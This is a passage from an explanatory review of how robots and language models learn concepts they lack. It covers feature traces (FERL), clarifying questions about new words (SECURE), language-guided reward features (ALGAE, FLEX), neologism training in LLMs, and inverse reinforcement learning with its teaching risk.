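| 1 | 465 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,860 | 12 |
| 10 | 4,650 | 90 |

These totals overstate how much information the data contain. All 465 pairs follow from the order of the same 31 states, so the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the rest. Bobu and colleagues note that giving the same trace ten times would be no different from giving it once. The robot learns more from traces that start in different places and go in different directions.

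The ordering loss leaves a further gap, because it never compares one trace with another. The network could satisfy it by falling from 0.9 to 0.6 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0.1 along the next, in which case the far end of the first would score higher than a point directly above the laptop on the second. The robot therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. For each pair of starting states, and each pair of end states, it adds a start/end loss:

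−log P(s ≻ s′) − log P(s′ ≻ s)

This loss is smallest when the network gives both states in a pair the same value. Ten traces yield only 90 of these start/end pairs, compared with 4,650 ordered pairs, so the researchers repeat each start/end pair several times and multiply its loss by 10 to keep the ordering loss from outweighing it.

Sometimes a person cannot start a trace where the feature is strongest or end it where the feature is absent. They can then give the feature's strength at either end as a percentage, such as 30% if it is only weakly present at the start.

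### Returning to the original push

Once the network is trained, the robot adds it to its list of features with a weight of zero. Its behaviour does not change yet, which is sensible, because the traces show what the feature is without showing how much the person cares about it. For that, the robot goes back to the push that it could not explain. It compares the feature totals (Φ) of the path as bent by the push with those of the path it had planned:

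new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α sets the size of the step. (Bobu and colleagues put a minus sign before α, in effect treating the weights as costs.)

Suppose the new laptop feature totals 1 on the straight route and 0 on the detour, and α is 0.2. Pushing the robot onto the detour changes the feature total by −1, so the feature's weight moves from 0 to −0.2. The straight route's reward drops from 1.32 to 1.12, which is still higher than the detour's 1.02, so the robot sets off over the laptop again. A second push lowers the weight to −0.4 and the straight route's reward to 0.92, so the robot takes the detour.

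The push also lengthened the path by 0.5. A robot that updated every weight would lower its estimate of how much the person cares about short paths. FERL avoids this by updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. After a lesson, that is the feature the person has just taught.

### How good the taught features were

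The researchers first taught six features themselves, on a real seven-joint arm. Four were straightforward: height above the table, whether the cup is upright, horizontal distance from a laptop, and personal space around someone. The fifth was the laptop feature again, tested with the laptop somewhere it had never been during training. The sixth covered the area around two objects and, to a lesser extent, the gap between them. For each feature, they trained networks on different numbers of traces and compared the networks' outputs with the true feature at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many far from any trace.

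Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well, and most features improved with more traces. With ten traces, the networks closely matched the true features, except for the two-object network, which captured only the general shape. That network improved when the researchers cut its input from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered, the positions of the robot's hand and the two objects, which suggests it had been picking up accidental correlations.

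The researchers also helped the robot by giving each network only the kind of input its feature depended on, because training on positions and orientations together worked badly for some features. An automatic method chose the right kind of input about 85% of the time, but made the feature worse when it chose wrong. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the person which kind of input matters, a question much like the three in the study of nine spatial concepts.

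Twelve people who did not know the method then taught the table, laptop and personal-space features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to move a simulated arm. Their features had far smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001), and these errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). But an untrained network is a weak baseline, and a study with 12 people could easily miss a real gap between novices and experts.

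In the test of usefulness, when the robot lacked a single feature, a novice's version of it still led to a more accurate reward function than demonstrations alone. When the robot started with no features and had to combine several that novices had taught, the errors in those features added up and the advantage was no longer reliable. The researchers partly blame the mouse, and several participants complained that they knew which traces to give but couldn't draw them. The first result is more relevant to asking a person to teach a missing feature, since a robot in the middle of a task usually has most of its features and lacks one.

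### What traces may fail to teach

The 12 novices had an easier job than someone at home would. Before the test, they watched an instruction video, read a manual, and practised on another feature with feedback. All had technical backgrounds, and all but one were men. They also knew exactly what to teach, because the researchers had described each feature to them and shown it in three dimensions. Someone who has just pushed a robot's arm away may have only a vague sense that it was doing something wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, although this is how FERL would normally be used.

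Giving good traces also requires some understanding of how the robot learns. The person has to move the laptop between traces so that the robot learns to recognise it in new places. If the laptop stays put, the robot can't tell whether the traces were about the laptop or about that part of the table. Most people would have no reason to think of this. The robot could take over some of this work by choosing the starting positions itself. It could train several networks on the same traces and ask for a new trace wherever the networks' outputs differ most, but this is only a proposal.

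A badly taught feature may be worse than none, and FERL gives the robot no way to reject one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could recalculate β̂ for the original push and keep the feature only if the push now makes sense. This test would be lenient, because an extra feature adds a condition that the gentlest equivalent push, u\*, has to meet. Even if the feature is nonsense, u\* can't become gentler and β̂ can't fall. They also suggest showing the person what the robot has learned, or how it would now behave, and letting them decide whether to keep the feature. This may be more promising, since the participants who taught best were more confident than the others, before they saw the result, that the robot had learned the right feature.

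FERL also assumes that the robot knows exactly where everything is, which a robot with only a camera does not. The study of nine concepts offers a partial solution. Bobu and colleagues used a few hundred labels to train a model of each concept on exact positions in a simulator, then used that model to label 80,000 simulated depth-camera views. Networks trained on those views mostly reached at least 80% accuracy with 500 original labels, which an expert could provide in about ten minutes. Networks trained directly on the camera data with the same number of labels did no better than guessing on six of the nine concepts. The original labels in this comparison were simulated and error-free, but a separate test found that the first stage, training on exact positions, could tolerate errors in up to about 10% of its labels.

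Some features do not fit the form of a trace. A strict rule, such as never crossing a line on the table, has no gradual decline for a person to demonstrate. "Slow down near fragile things" depends on speed, but the networks in these experiments received only positions or orientations. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as their example of a feature that is too abstract to trace. A person can push a robot arm away because its movement near them makes them uneasy, without knowing which position is most uncomfortable or which direction leads steadily away from it.

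## The case for learning the concept through words and pointing

People who cannot trace a feature with a robot's arm may still be able to name it or point to an example. Speaking is also quick, as the short answers to feature questions in Cakmak and Thomaz's study showed. Words can also single something out in a way that movements cannot. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", there is little doubt that they mean the laptop and not the papers beside it.

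*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses this sentence to argue that people should convey missing features in language. The sentence identifies what matters (the laptop) and suggests why (coffee would damage it). A robot that infers the reason can also protect a phone that nobody has mentioned. The researchers still want demonstrations, but only to work out how much each feature matters.

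Words can also make a gap easier to detect. A robot that learns from pushes needs a statistical test to suspect that it lacks a concept, whereas a robot that receives a spoken instruction can check each word against its vocabulary. This check only catches unfamiliar words. If someone asks for "the good cup" and means the one their daughter made, the robot will find both "good" and "cup" in its vocabulary and won't detect that it lacks the intended concept.

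### Two Granny Smith apples

*SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns unfamiliar words through conversation. Its main example is the instruction "Put the two granny smith apples inside a basket". The robot's object detector could find apples but could not reliably tell varieties apart, and it found nothing when the researchers gave it only the words "granny smith".

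When the robot meets a word it does not have, it adds the word to its vocabulary and gives every object a probability of 0.5 of fitting it, which represents complete ignorance. It then considers every possible way of labelling the objects. The weight of a labelling is the product of the starting probabilities of all its labels, and the probability of any statement is

P(statement) = weight of labellings that fit the conversation and make the statement true / weight of all labellings that fit the conversation

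Suppose there are five apples on the table. Each either is or isn't a Granny Smith, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible labellings, all equally likely at the start. But the person said "the two granny smith apples", which implies that there are exactly two. Only ten labellings fit that, so the robot can rule out the other 22 before asking any questions.

| Evidence so far | Labellings left, with logic | Chance that each remaining apple is a Granny Smith | Labellings left, without logic | Chance that each remaining apple is a Granny Smith |
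|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 50% | 32 | 50% |
| The instruction | 10 | 40% | 32 | 50% |
| The person points to one Granny Smith | 4 | 25% | 16 | 50% |
| The person points to "the two granny smiths" | 1 | 0% | 8 | 50% |

A robot without the logic learns only that the apples the person points to are Granny Smiths, while a robot with it also learns that the other three are not.

The robot needs these negative examples to recognise Granny Smiths on another day. It averages the visual features of the apples it classifies as Granny Smiths, does the same for those it classifies as something else, and judges a new apple by comparing it with the two averages. It uses an apple as a negative example once the probability that it is a Granny Smith falls to about 35%. In the five-apple case, asking to see just one Granny Smith could therefore backfire, because the other Granny Smith would drop to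 25% and the robot would use it as a negative example.

### What a question costs

Questions take up the person's time, so Rubavicius and colleagues give each one a cost:

C(q) = C_point × (number of objects to point to) + C_ref × (number of descriptive terms in the question)

In simulation, the cost of a question was 0.1 per object plus 0.1 per term, so "Show me the one red cube", with one object and two terms, had a cost of 0.3. For the apples, the costs were raised to 0.2 per object and 0.6 per term to encourage the robot to ask only when it was very unsure. "Show me a granny smith" then had a cost of 0.8, while "show me the two granny smiths" had a cost of 1.0 and told the robot everything it needed for the task.

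The robot earns 1 for completing the task and loses 1 for a mistake. If p is the probability that its best labelling is right, it expects to earn 2p − 1 by acting at once. With ten equally likely labellings, that comes to −0.8, which is better than the −1.0 it would pay to see both apples. A robot that looked only at the immediate reward would therefore guess. To avoid this, the researchers have the robot add a term for how much it expects to learn:

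value of an action = θ₁ × expected information gain + θ₂ × expected reward

The robot learns the two weights through practice in simulation. It can build questions only from words in the instruction, and it avoids combining those words in new ways. If the instruction mentions a red cylinder and a cube, for example, it won't ask to see a red cube, because there may not be one.

A robot that acts too early can still learn from the person's objections. If it is asked for Granny Smiths, picks up the wrong apple, and hears "No. This is a golden delicious", it concludes that the apple is a Golden Delicious and not a Granny Smith. It can rule out Granny Smith only because the person objected to the action, since an object can have several labels (a cube can be both red and dotted). If the robot announces too soon that it has finished, and the person points to an apple and says "No. This is a granny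 smith", it learns that it had mislabelled that apple.

### Tests with blocks and apples

Rubavicius and colleagues compared this robot with two simpler ones. One could ask questions but drew no logical conclusions from the answers, and the other could not ask questions and learned only from corrections.

In simulation, the robots started with no words for colours, shapes or textures and rearranged blocks in 60 scenes. A program played the person. Both robots that could ask questions earned significantly more reward than the one that could not. The robot with logic earned more than the robot with questions alone in most scenes. It was also better at identifying the right objects at the start of each task, by about 5% over the robot with questions alone and about 10% over the robot that learned from corrections.

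Logic also made the robot less vulnerable to bad starting assumptions. The researchers raised the starting probability of every texture to 0.7, so that the robots expected each block to be plain, dotted and starry at once. The robot with questions alone then became about as bad at identifying objects as the robot with only corrections, while the robot with logic did about as well as before. When the researchers lowered the probability to 0.3, the three robots no longer differed significantly. Logic mostly lets a robot infer what objects are not, which a robot with low starting probabilities already assumes.

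The apple experiment used four tables, each with exactly two Granny Smiths among other varieties, and a real robot arm went through them in all 24 possible orders. The robots started from the object detector's scores instead of 0.5. The robot with logic averaged a total reward of 0.47 over the four tables, compared with −3.45 for the robot with questions alone and −3.70 for the robot with only corrections. In one recorded run, the robot with logic asked to see the two Granny Smiths at the first table and needed no help at the second. The robot with questions alone asked to see one Granny Smith, then picked up two Golden Delicious apples.

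The large difference in reward is only weak evidence that the robot learned the concept. A robot that asked to see the two Granny Smiths at every table, and forgot the answer each time, would lose 1 and gain 1 at each, for a total of zero. An average of 0.47 is only slightly better. The robot with logic also scored 52% on identifying Granny Smiths at the start of each task, about the same as the 51% of the robot that only received corrections. Most of its advantage seems to have come from the person pointing out the right apples each time. That is still useful to someone who wants the apples in the basket, but four tables may be too few to teach a robot what a Granny Smith looks like.

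The logic also depends on people choosing their words carefully. If someone says "the two apples" without noticing a third behind the bowl, the robot will wrongly use the third apple as an example of what they don't want. Rubavicius and colleagues assume that the person is cooperative and leave out vague words such as "some" and "few".

### From a complaint to a feature

Pointing works for things a person can see, but "keep coffee away from anything it could damage" describes a relation between the cup and many objects, some of which aren't in the room. A language model can turn a sentence like this into a feature by writing a short program that calculates it.

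*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this with very little language from the person. Its method, ALGAE, starts with a single feature, distance to the goal. The robot learns weights from demonstrations, plans the best path it can, and gives a language model its path and the person's. The model identifies the one feature that best explains the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot adds this feature, relearns the weights, and repeats until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

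The researchers scored each robot from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. When they moved the laptop to a new place after training, ALGAE scored 0.93. A robot that learned directly from raw positions and angles scored 0.38, no better than choosing paths at random. Asking the language model to list all the relevant features in advance gave a score of only 0.54, partly because the model listed many irrelevant ones. But ALGAE had no advantage when the missing feature was distance from a person. It scored 0.53 with the person in a new place, the same as a language model that wrote the whole reward function without seeing a demonstration.

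ALGAE can only add features. The newer system, FLEX, makes three kinds of edit in response to a spoken or typed correction. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it works as follows:

- **Add.** The language model judges whether the existing features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature, distance to the laptop, and writes the code for it.
- **Generalise.** The model summarises the intent behind the complaint in a sentence or two, then checks whether any feature should be broader. "Laptop" becomes "electronics".
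- **Mask.** The model goes through the features one at a time and removes any that the task doesn't need, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations. The order of the edits matters because a feature has to exist before the model can broaden it, and the model should evaluate the feature's relevance once the feature is in its final form.

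The researchers tested FLEX on a simulated grid where, for example, a robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge. They compared it with ALGAE, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list of features and can only remove items from it, and with a single request to the language model to rewrite the whole list. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Single rewrite | FLEX |
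|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Unsurprisingly, a system with three kinds of edit scores best on a test built from combinations of those edits. The single rewrite is the fairer comparison because it can make the same edits, but its results were erratic. It scored 0.99 when it had to add one feature and remove another, but only 0.64 when it just had to add one.

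FLEX's individual steps were less reliable than these scores suggest. In 105 separate trials of each step, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error.

### Twelve people correct a robot

The researchers also asked 12 people to correct a simulated robot arm as it carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable things, and a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal method, typing five corrections in a row with each while the objects on the table changed.

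Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and leaving other behaviour unchanged (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the removal method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031), and did not rate it significantly easier to use than either method. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

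Like the novices who taught feature traces, these participants already knew what to teach, because the researchers told them the preference and let them replay the ideal path beside the robot's actual one. The study therefore shows that FLEX can interpret ordinary phrasing of a common-sense preference. It didn't test whether people can put a half-formed preference of their own into words. Peng and colleagues warned in earlier work that this may be hard.

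### When the language model misreads the person

FLEX and ALGAE both rely on a language model to infer what the person meant. If the model lacks the person's concept, its guess at the missing feature may be working code that repeats the original misunderstanding.

In the laptop example, the person gave no reason for protecting the laptop, so the language model supplied the "why". Its reason is probably right, because most people who worry about a laptop worry about damage to electronics. But suppose this person is worried because the laptop belongs to their employer. They would also want the robot to keep coffee away from the work documents on the table, and wouldn't mind if it carried coffee over their own old phone. A robot that generalised to "electronics" would get both wrong.

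As tested, FLEX could not have found the right generalisation here. It broadens features using a list of properties attached to each object. The laptop's list was "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's was "phone", "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Neither list included ownership. The robot's hypothesis space is still limited, now by the properties it can use to build features. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Peng and colleagues likewise say that ALGAE works only where the language model's assumptions match the behaviour the person wants.

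Each system has a way to catch a misreading. ALGAE checks the new feature against the demonstration and looks for another feature if the robot's path still doesn't match. This is a good test in principle, because the demonstration comes from the person, not the language model. In the simulated experiments, however, the researchers measured the match using the true features, which a robot in someone's home would not have. They suggest that the person would be the ideal judge.

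FLEX asks the language model whether the existing features already cover the person's complaint, but a model that has misread a sentence may well get this wrong too. The person's next correction is a more reliable safeguard. In one test sequence, the robot is first told by mistake to go near the bowl, and it drops the bowl feature once the person tells it to ignore the bowl.

The weakness of waiting for corrections is that an overly narrow feature can go unnoticed, as in the earlier example of the electric drill. Later in the same sequence, a phone lies beside the laptop, so a robot that avoids only laptops also avoids the phone until someone takes the laptop away. In the tests, FLEX usually learned the full preference after one or two corrections, so it often broadened the feature before this could matter. When it doesn't, the person finds out only when the robot fails to avoid the phone.

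In their earlier work, Peng and colleagues let the language model question the person when it is unsure of its guess. That helps only if the model is unsure when it is wrong, and a model could easily be confident in a reading that fits most people, such as "electronics", even when the person means something else.

SECURE is better protected against this problem because the person decides which apples are Granny Smiths. Even a private word would work if the objects it refers to look alike. Pointing to the laptop and the documents would help the employee less, because the robot learns from how objects look, which wouldn't show who owns them.

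### Teaching language models new words

A text-only language model cannot ask anyone to point to what a new word means, so it has to learn the word from the sentences around it. Unfamiliar words can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that replacing a single word in a text with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average.

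Training can make models better at learning a new word from a few examples. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took ordinary sentences that shared a rare word, replaced the word with a placeholder, and trained Meta's Llama-3 8B to write another sentence that used it. After training on thousands of words, the model was given four sentences for each of four new words and had to choose which word belonged in another sentence. Training raised its accuracy on this test from 78% to 87%. It also raised accuracy from 64% to 83% at distinguishing, for example, a new noun from a new verb after one sentence for each.

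One sentence was often enough for the model to infer the gist of a word, but not its exact meaning. The model read a sentence about a collector who sighed and called an antique watch a "swiz", and inferred that a swiz is something that isn't genuine. The word means a deception or trick, so the model missed the intent to deceive. The sentence fits both meanings, so this wasn't a failure of reasoning. But people often choose an unusual word to make just such a distinction.

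Most of the test words were real ones that Llama may have seen before. Wang and colleagues also used 33 invented concepts, which are closer to missing concepts. Each blended two familiar things, such as a cello and a bagpipe. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the practised model's new sentences to the original's by 55% to 42%. But when the researchers started from the instruction-following version of Llama, the judge preferred the original's sentences by 52% to 36%.

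A different approach is to teach the model a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to refer to each other's concepts. Their method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, until using the word in a request produces the right kind of answer. In one demonstration, they asked Google's Gemma to guess a number between 1 and 9. It kept choosing 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

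In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. They trained each word on 2,100 examples (700 questions with three answers each). On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the small Gemma model's usual answers and the examples. Putting just ten examples in the prompt, without any training, closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, but 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A capable model may therefore need only a handful of examples, which a person could write in a few minutes.

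However, none of these seven concepts was really missing. The researchers produced the examples by giving another model plain English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so each new word named something that models could already do. They came closer to a missing concept with a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than Gemma's usual ones, a quality that is hard to describe in words. For that concept, five examples in the prompt produced the right kind of answer 28% of the time, compared with 67% for a trained word. A model seems to need only a few examples to identify a concept it already has, but many more to learn one it lacks.

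A person who has taught a model a word can check what the model took it to mean by asking for a definition or a synonym, but the answer can be very strange. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word meaning "single-sentence", and when they asked for synonyms, one that Gemma gave was "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its average answer shrank from 43 sentences to 16. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" was a reasonable synonym for the models, but a person who read it would have concluded that Gemma hadn't learned the word.

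A definition can also sound right when it isn't. The researchers tested each of the model's explanations by substituting it for the new word in a request and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. Longer explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word that meant "use 'like' as often as possible", so the model's explanation of that word missed most of what it had learned. Someone teaching a private word could run a simpler test by giving the model a few new cases and checking whether it applies the word as they would.

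## The case for asking for demonstrations

Someone who cannot name a concept, point to it or trace it may still act on it correctly. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they balance, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. Similarly, a person who feels uneasy when a robot arm swings past them may not know what is wrong with the movement, but they can move the arm by hand in a way that feels right.

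A robot can also ask for a demonstration without knowing what concept it is missing. If it learns directly from raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and the objects around it, nobody has to list the right feature beforehand.

### Plates and almonds

Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016). The researchers taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a plate gently in a chosen slot of a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People guided the arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task, and a neural network learned from these to score the robot's movements, without hand-designed features. The researchers had also tried writing a scoring rule for the plate task by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively under that rule that it cracked a plate.

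With the learned rule, the robot placed the plate correctly every time, while an earlier method that used the same kind of demonstrations never did. The robot poured the almonds successfully in 85% of attempts, compared with 10% for the earlier method. A simpler rule, linear in the robot's measurements, never poured them successfully. The cup has to stay upright until it reaches the other cup and then tip, so the correct angle changes during the task.

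The network could still learn only from its inputs, which for the plate were the position and speed of the robot's hand relative to the slot. No number of demonstrations could have taught it to keep the plate away from a laptop, because those inputs didn't include the laptop's location. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn from raw pixels, which record everything in the camera's view, but they found the problem too underdetermined to solve.

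### How a network learns a reward function

The basic method is deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for small grid worlds. It keeps the noisily rational person but replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which takes in a description of a state and returns its reward. The probability that a person takes a particular path is then

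P(path) ∝ exp(sum of the rewards along the path)

Training repeats five steps:

1. The network gives every state a reward. At the start, these rewards are arbitrary.
2. The robot works out how a noisily rational person with those rewards would behave.
3. It calculates how often that person would visit each state.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the visits in the demonstrations. If the result is positive, the state's reward is too low, and if it is negative, the reward is too high.
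5. It passes these differences back through the network and adjusts the connections so that each reward moves in the right direction.

Suppose the robot can carry the coffee over the laptop or around it, and the person goes around it in nine of ten demonstrations. For simplicity, assume each route has one spot of its own, and each update adds the difference from step 4 to that spot's reward.

| Updates | Reward above the laptop | Reward on the detour | Predicted share of detours |
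|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 69% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 0.61 | 77% |
| 3 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 81% |
| Many | −1.10 | 1.10 | 90% |

Learning stops when the predictions match the demonstrations. In this example each spot has its own reward, but a network uses the same connections for every state. Lowering the reward above the laptop therefore also lowers it in similar states. If the network's inputs include the laptop's position, it can in principle learn to avoid the laptop wherever it is.

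Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a complicated concept from demonstrations. They coloured each square of a grid red or blue. A square was good if exactly four of the nine squares in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood were blue, bad if exactly five were, and neutral otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this rule, and a person would struggle to convey it with a feature trace because the value doesn't decrease steadily in any direction. The network reconstructed the rule accurately from 128 computer-generated demonstrations, even though 30% of the actions in them were random.

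In that test, the network received the colours of all nine squares at once. When it had to learn that neighbouring squares mattered, it needed more demonstrations but performed almost as well.

On a grid, a computer can carry out steps 2 and 3 exactly. A robot arm has too many possible movements for that, so Finn and colleagues had the robot try movements that scored well under its current rule and used these to estimate what else the person might have done. The robot made 90 of these attempts while learning the plate task, which a household might find inconvenient.

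### Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

The table's final rewards, −1.10 and 1.10, predict 90% detours, but so does any other pair with the same difference of 2.2, such as −2.2 and 0, or 0 and 2.2. The choice between pairs matters once somebody clears a new route across the table, through a spot whose reward is 0. The new route is as good as the detour if the rewards are −2.2 and 0, but as bad as going over the laptop if they are 0 and 2.2. The demonstrations don't show which is right, because nobody took the new route in them.

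The main objection to relying on demonstrations is that infinitely many reward functions could explain what the expert did, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as "inherently ill-posed". The problem gets worse with a flexible network and many inputs. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot then needs a large and varied set of demonstrations to rule out the wrong explanations, and that these take a lot of work to collect.

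In the almond task, Finn and colleagues' robot succeeded 85% of the time when it kept adjusting its scoring rule while practising with the cup in a new position. When it reused the rule it had already learned and practised only the movement, its success rate was 34%. The researchers concluded that for complex skills, the learned rules tend to explain the demonstrations only locally.

A deep network has nearly the opposite problem from a robot that lacks a feature. Its hypothesis space probably contains the right reward function, but also a vast number of wrong ones that fit just as well. The network may also lose the warning that a low β provides.

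### Teaching risk

A short list of features leaves the robot with fewer explanations to choose from, but demonstrations can then mislead it in a different way. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a learner that sees only some of the features that matter to its teacher. They assumed that its behaviour matches the teacher's totals for every feature it can see, so it copies the teacher well as far as it can tell.

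One example is a row of five squares with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle square. The teacher walks to the right end and then steps back and forth between the two best squares. The learner can perfectly match the teacher's visits to the middle square by walking to the left end and stepping back and forth between the two worst squares.

A person who shows a robot the ideal behaviour may get a worse result than one who shows it something mediocre. Suppose the teacher gives a mediocre demonstration, stepping back and forth between the middle square and the one to its right. If the learner copies this the wrong way round, it steps between the middle square and the one to its left, which is a much smaller mistake than reversing the ideal demonstration.

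Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a number they call the teaching risk, ρ. Let θ\* be the person's true weights, scaled so that their length is 1, and let A be the matrix that converts the true features into the ones the learner sees. Then

ρ = the largest value of θ\* · v, for any v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the true features. The condition Av = 0 means the learner cannot see the change, and ‖v‖ ≤ 1 limits its size. The teaching risk is therefore the most reward that an invisible change of size 1 can add or take away. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that affects the reward and 1 if it sees nothing that does.

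If the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the length of the part of θ\* that corresponds to the missing features. In the original coffee example, the person's weights were 0.8 for an upright cup, 0.6 for a short path and −0.9 for passing over the laptop. Scaled to length 1, these become 0.59, 0.45 and −0.67, so a robot without the laptop feature has a teaching risk of 0.67. If the person hardly minded about the laptop, with a weight of −0.1, the risk would be 0.10.

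When the learner matches the teacher on everything it can see, the teaching risk limits how much worse it can do:

difference in true reward ≤ ρ × ‖difference in feature totals‖

Suppose two detours are equally long, but one loops back over the laptop. The person demonstrates the safe one. The robot sees the same uprightness and length in both, so it may take either. The routes differ by 1 in the laptop feature, so the wrong choice lowers the scaled reward by 0.67, the largest loss possible under the formula.

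Better demonstrations cannot lower ρ, because it depends only on the person's weights and on what the learner can see. Haug and colleagues therefore propose that the teacher also teach features, starting with the one that reduces ρ the most, and have the learner copy the demonstrations again after each addition. In simulated grids of 400 squares, this worked much better than teaching randomly chosen features. It did almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training with each available feature before choosing one.

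The teaching risk describes a worst case, and learners in these simulations often did well even when it was fairly high. It is also hard to use in practice, because calculating it requires knowing both θ\* and A. A robot doesn't know how much the person cares about features it cannot see, and few people know what a robot can see.

In theory, the learner might at least be able to detect the gap. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that whenever ρ is above zero, even a teacher who behaves optimally looks imperfect under every reward function the learner can consider. But a learner that expects people to make random errors may mistake a small imperfection for one of them.

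### Demonstrations against feature traces

A network with the right inputs avoids this blind spot but has to choose among far more explanations. Bobu and colleagues tested how much that matters by comparing deep inverse reinforcement learning with FERL, which learns features from traces. To give demonstrations a fair chance, they supplied the network with the features the robot already had and chose varied, informative demonstrations. Each demonstration contained about twice as many states as a feature trace (on average, 61 against 31).

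In the first tests, the robot lacked one feature: distance from the laptop, height above the table or a person's personal space. FERL's reward function was closer to the true one than the network's at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. FERL's error fell with more traces, but the network's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The network learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to trade that off against the other feature that mattered. Movements planned with FERL's reward function were also significantly better (p = 0.0001).

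FERL still outperformed the network when novices taught it features (p < 0.0001), even though the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert supplied the pushes that determined how much the new feature mattered.

The results were more mixed when the robot started with no features. In that case, FERL used up to ten traces for each feature and one to three demonstrations to set the weights, while the network received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, depending on the number of features.

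| What the robot had to learn | Features taught by an expert | Features taught by novices |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | FERL better at every amount of data | FERL better |
| Everything, with one simple feature | Similar, given enough demonstrations | No reliable difference |
| Everything, with two or three features | FERL better | No reliable difference |

The simple feature was height above the table, which a network can learn easily because it depends on a single coordinate.

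These experiments support asking for traces when one feature is missing, but they don't rule out demonstrations. The main measure was the accuracy of the reward function at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, including many that no sensible demonstration would pass through. This measure favors a method that collects evidence about bad positions. Someone who just wants plates put in the same rack every evening may be satisfied with a reward function that is accurate only near the rack. The network also never learned from novices, so nobody knows how much their demonstrations would have harmed it.

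### Finding out what the demonstrations neglected

Asking for more demonstrations helps only if the new ones show what the earlier ones left out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for features that the person neglected. Merker and colleagues reason that people keep a feature within a narrow range when they are paying attention to it, and let the others vary. If the cup passes the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres in three demonstrations but hardly tilts in any of them, the person was probably concentrating on the tilt.

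To give the robot a standard for how much variation is a lot, the researchers simulate people who care about different combinations of features. They record how much each feature varies when the simulated person cares about it and when they don't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records to find which set of features the person most probably ignored. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the cup's distance from a fork.

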